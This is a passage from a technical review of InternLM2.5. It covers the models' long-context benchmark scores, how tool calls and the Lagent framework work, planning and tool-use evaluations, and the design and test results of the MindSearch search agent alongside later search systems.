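| GLM-4-9B | 1M | 94.7 | 92.8 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64K |
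| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 1M | 96.8 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 84.4 | >128K |

InternLM2.5 has a million-token window but an effective length of only 4K, which makes its results look worse than the underlying scores. It missed the threshold at 8K by 0.1 point, and with 6,500 examples at each length, chance could easily move the score by more than that. The score fell by fewer than 3 points between 8K and 32K, and the serious decline began only at 64K.

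Most of InternLM2.5's shortfall against Llama 3.1 is already there in short texts. At 4K, InternLM2.5 scored 88.1, while the other three models scored about 95 or higher. Between 4K and 128K, InternLM2.5 lost 19.2 points, about the same as Llama 3.1's 18.5. Its weakness at following formats is probably not the main reason for the low score at 4K, because RULER supplies the opening words of the answer and only checks whether the right values appear in it.

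InternLM2.5 compares less well with GLM-4, which is nearly the same size, came out at about the same time and also claims a million tokens. GLM-4 lost only 11.6 points and beat InternLM2.5 by more than 14 at 128K. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-1M, from January 2025, did slightly better than GLM-4. Its figures come from Alibaba's own paper, and the listed effective length looks like a mistake. By RULER's rule it should be 64K, since 84.4 is below the threshold.

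RULER only tests contexts up to 128K tokens, an eighth of InternLM's advertised window. Performance already declines up to that length, so there is little reason to expect good results at a million tokens on anything harder than retrieval. Hsieh and colleagues also caution that RULER's artificial tasks can't replace realistic ones. When using the 1M variant, it seems sensible to select the relevant passages first and keep inputs to about 32K tokens where possible, much as the team's own MindSearch program divides its reading among many short contexts. The full window is best kept for looking up single facts that a person can then check.

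### How to test a long-context claim

A user with documents of their own can learn more from a small test than from any of these benchmarks. The following steps avoid the problems described above:

1. Count the input with the model's own tokenizer and make sure that the software doesn't cut it short. NeedleBench measures length with GPT-4's tokenizer, so its token counts don't match InternLM2.5's exactly.
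2. Write 50 or more questions about private documents or invented facts. Ask them once without any document, and discard those that the model can already answer.
3. Ask the rest with only the relevant passages in the prompt. This gives the score that the model can reach without a long input.
4. Add unrelated text of the same kind until the input reaches 8K, 32K, 128K and finally the full length. Don't repeat the filler, and move the relevant passages between the beginning, middle and end.
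5. Include questions that need several passages or a count over the whole text, and report their scores separately.
6. Repeat the test with a second prompt. If the scores change a lot, fix the prompt before judging the model.

OpenCompass' *Needle In A Haystack Evaluation* explains how to run NeedleBench, for those who prefer a ready-made test. NeedleBench's second version changed the data and tasks, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

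Million-token windows are much more common in 2026, and developers still reach them in a similar way. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, for example, has a window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million by rescaling its rotary encoding.

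## Using tools and searching the web

InternLM's third claim includes better instruction following, tool selection and reflection, which would be improvements in the models themselves. It also includes searching across 100 web pages, but that ability comes largely from MindSearch, which also works with other models.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it can't look up the weather by itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program carries the request out. InternLM's *Chat Format* describes the format for the InternLM2 chat models, using a question about today's weather in Shanghai:

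1. The developer puts a list of tools in the prompt, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The list here has one function, get_current_weather, with two parameters: a location (required) and a unit (optional).
2. The model writes that it will look up the weather. It then produces a special token that opens an action, another that marks it as a call to an ordinary tool, and a JSON request with the function's name and the location "Shanghai". A closing token ends the action.
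3. The program running the model carries out the call and adds the result, a temperature of 22, to the conversation. The result has its own role, "environment", which keeps it apart from the user's messages.
4. The model reads the result and answers that it is 22 degrees Celsius in Shanghai.

Neither the request nor the result specifies a unit, so "Celsius" is a guess. It's a sensible one for Shanghai, but a call can go through without error and still lead to a wrong answer.

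For calculations and data analysis, the model can write Python code instead of the JSON request. The program runs the code and returns the output in the same way.

InternLM2.5 uses the same special tokens. According to *Fixed Tool Calls*, a user's repaired version of the 7B chat model, the original settings excluded these tokens from the output. A program that relies on the tokens to detect tool calls would therefore miss every call.

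Developers also have to decide how far to trust the model's function calls. In an LMDeploy example, InternLM2-Chat-7B generates a call to the function "add" with the values 3 and 5, and the user's program computes 8 using Python's eval command, which executes whatever text it receives. That is fine for a demonstration, but a public service should first check the function and its values against a list of permitted ones.

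Many tasks take several tool calls, which InternLM's open-source framework *Lagent* (2023) manages. Developers define tools as "actions", and an "agent" component connects them to the model. The example in InternLM's *Lagent* guide gives InternLM2.5-7B-Chat access to Google search and a Python interpreter. It uses the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it can answer.

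### The missing tool-use scores

In its code repository, InternLM says the chat models have "excellent tool utilization capabilities" and can call functions without seeing solved examples first. Neither the repository nor the model card includes a tool-use score to support these claims.

The omission is odd because the team had a suitable test. The repository refers readers to OpenCompass' *T-Eval* (2023), which separately scores instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval (picking the right tool), understanding and review (judging how a tool call went). It therefore covers all three claimed improvements. Cai and colleagues had reported that InternLM2's 7B chat model was the best of its size on T-Eval, but the team gives no figure showing whether InternLM2.5 improved on this.

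A single T-Eval score would still need careful interpretation, because the required answer format can greatly affect results. In *ToLeaP* (2025), a comparison of open models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.59 on instruction following when it answered in plain text and 98.67 in JSON. Llama 2's 7B chat model scored 68.71 in plain text and 0.25 in JSON. InternLM2.5 did poorly on general format-following tests, so developers should try it with the exact format they plan to use.

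The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, another common test, checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right parameters. InternLM doesn't report a result from it either.

The best outside evidence concerns planning. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, gave models a task and a list of possible actions. The models had to break the task into steps and mark which steps depend on which others. The researchers compared each plan with a reference plan and looked for the largest part that the two have in common. If that part has $k$ steps, the score is

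$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n_{\text{plan}} + n_{\text{reference}}}$$

where the two $n$ are the numbers of steps in the model's plan and in the reference. A six-step plan that shares four steps with a five-step reference scores 8/11, or about 73%. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Function calls | Problem solving | Simulated environments | Open-ended tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | 52.99 | 57.80 | 48.09 | 21.27 | 45.03 |
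| Qwen2-7B | 55.50 | 52.13 | 46.25 | 20.89 | 43.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.62 | 46.79 | 36.40 | 25.48 | 38.08 |
| GLM-4-9B | 36.34 | 40.15 | 36.15 | 22.56 | 33.80 |
| GPT-4 | 62.11 | 55.24 | 56.17 | 36.36 | 52.47 |

InternLM2.5 has the highest average of the small models and beats GPT-4 on problem solving. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so they had no obvious reason to favour InternLM. On function calls, the category closest to InternLM's claim, Qwen2 is ahead by 2.5 points. The test also covers only the plan, so a model can score well and still fill in a parameter wrongly when it makes the call.

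Training improves this kind of planning. After Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2.5 on their 18,000 examples, its average score rose from 45.03 to 69.33. On database tasks not included in the training, it rose less, from 42.20 to 50.97.

"Reflection" is the hardest of the claimed improvements to judge. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested it by planting errors in a series of tool calls, such as a tool that doesn't exist, a missing parameter or a connection that times out. The model had to notice the mistake and correct it, or retry a failed call a few times and then move on. The main results don't include InternLM2.5, and models of similar size vary too much to guess its score. Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged whether there was an error 83% of the time, and GLM-4-9B did so 56% of the time. Three models fine-tuned specifically for tool use had the lowest overall scores,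 so training a model to call tools evidently doesn't teach it to recover from errors.

### How MindSearch divides up a question

*MindSearch 思·索* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model in two roles. A planner breaks a question into smaller ones, and several searchers look up the answers.

The planner represents its work as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never loop back. Each node is a sub-question, and an arrow means that one sub-question needs another's answer. When Chen and colleagues simply asked models to plan a whole search, the sub-questions were too broad. They therefore have the planner add nodes and arrows by writing short pieces of Python, since models tend to be good at code.

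Suppose a user asks which is higher, the highest mountain in the country that hosted the 2010 football World Cup or the highest in the 2014 host. MindSearch might proceed like this:

1. The planner adds two nodes, "Which country hosted the 2010 World Cup?" and the same question for 2014. Neither depends on the other, so two searchers work on them at the same time.
2. The searchers return South Africa and Brazil. The planner reads both answers and adds two more nodes, one for the height of each country's highest mountain, with an arrow from the matching host country.
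3. Two searchers look up the mountains, again in parallel, and return about 3,450 metres for South Africa and just under 3,000 for Brazil.
4. The planner adds an end node and writes the final answer, South Africa.

Each searcher takes up to four steps. It first rewrites its sub-question as several similar queries, to find more relevant pages. It then sends these to search engines and merges the results, removing duplicate addresses. The model picks the most promising pages based on their titles and summaries, and only those pages go into its input in full. Finally, it writes a short answer for the planner.

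A searcher given only a sub-question about South Africa's highest mountain might return the mountain's name but not its height. MindSearch therefore also gives each searcher the response from the parent node, which in this example is the host country, and the response from the root node, which represents the user's original question.

The planner never receives the web pages, and each searcher is given only the text it needs for one sub-question. Chen and colleagues give 8,000 tokens as an example of a searcher's limited context. At 3,000 tokens a page, 100 full pages would come to 300,000 tokens, but no single call to the model has to hold them all. MindSearch's ability to search 100 pages is therefore no evidence that the million-token window works, and the ordinary 7B chat model is enough to run it.

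Chen and colleagues give a higher capacity than the release does, more than 300 pages in under three minutes, and estimate that the same work would take a person about three hours. They don't report a timing experiment behind these figures or how many of the pages the searchers read in full. A person covering 300 pages in three hours would have only enough time to skim them, at 36 seconds a page.

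### Results on questions with fixed answers

Chen and colleagues tested MindSearch on Bamboogle, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, three public sets of questions that require combining facts. They ran InternLM2.5-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4o without search, with a simple ReAct search loop and with MindSearch. MuSiQue sorts its questions by how many facts they need. The HotpotQA column averages three levels of difficulty, and the last column averages all seven groups of questions.

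| Model and method | Bamboogle | MuSiQue, 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B, no search | 34.0 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 37.7 | 28.9 |
| InternLM2.5-7B, ReAct | 55.2 | 38.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| InternLM2.5-7B, MindSearch | 67.8 | 46.0 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 64.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 70.4 | 54.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 69.3 | 53.5 |
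| GPT-4o, ReAct | 75.2 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 13.3 | 74.7 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o, MindSearch | 76.8 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 14.6 | 77.3 | 59.8 |

MindSearch raised InternLM2.5's average by 20.3 points. Access to a search engine accounted for 14 of those points, and the planner and its graph added the other 6.3. GPT-4o without search still beat InternLM2.5 with MindSearch, 53.5 to 49.2. These question sets date from 2018 and 2022, so a large model may have memorized many of the answers, and it would have less of an advantage on recent news.

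On the four-fact questions, the graph made almost no difference to InternLM2.5, and GPT-4o did worse with MindSearch than without any search, although one would expect the graph to help most with long chains of facts. The scores are consistent with a set of only 75 questions, in which case InternLM2.5 got one more answer right and GPT-4o got four fewer. The test is too small to settle whether MindSearch helps with such questions.

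### The comparison with Perplexity and ChatGPT

For open-ended questions, Chen and colleagues collected 100 real queries and ran them through MindSearch with InternLM2.5-7B-Chat, through the paid version of the search service Perplexity, and through ChatGPT with search. Five experts, who did not know which system wrote each answer, voted for the one they preferred for depth, breadth and factual accuracy, and the majority vote decided the result.

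MindSearch won on depth and breadth. This is impressive for a 7B model, though both criteria tend to favour longer answers, and MindSearch's were more detailed.

Chen and colleagues contradict themselves on MindSearch's factual accuracy. They write in a figure caption that it won by a large margin on all three criteria, but they write in the main text that it did not do better on accuracy, and suspect that the detailed search results distracted the model from the original question. The main text is more believable because they try to explain the poor result there and name made-up information as a problem for future work. Someone using MindSearch for research should expect a thorough answer but check its facts.

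### Search agents since 2024

Later work supports the decision to have the planner write code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. Of 14 models, 11 did at least as well with code. These models, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, are much newer than InternLM2.5, so the result may not apply to it.

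Search agents have changed more. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, groups MindSearch with early systems that depend on conventional search engines and so miss information that a website shows only after a visitor clicks or fills something in. Newer agents operate a browser, and "deep research" systems combine browsing with search and other tools over much longer tasks. On the benchmark's 130 tasks, the best of ten systems, OpenAI's Deep Research, reached 50–70% of human performance in half the time. The grading also checks whether the cited pages support each statement, which would have been a useful test for MindSearch.

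Later systems have kept MindSearch's graph more than its reliance on search engines. In *Struct-Searcher*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Flash-Searcher, a 2025 system that also splits a task into a directed acyclic graph and runs independent parts in parallel. They consider agents that only accumulate evidence vulnerable, because an early mistake affects everything after it. In the World Cup example, if one searcher named the wrong host country, the next would look up the wrong mountain.

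Struct-Searcher, which handles images as well as text, keeps competing hypotheses in its graph and records which evidence supports or refutes each one. If a photo could show either the Eiffel Tower or Tokyo Tower, it looks for evidence on both before dropping one. This improved accuracy on one benchmark by a relative average of 17.2% across five models, but Struct-Searcher beat the next best system on the three benchmarks by only 0.7% to 3.7%.
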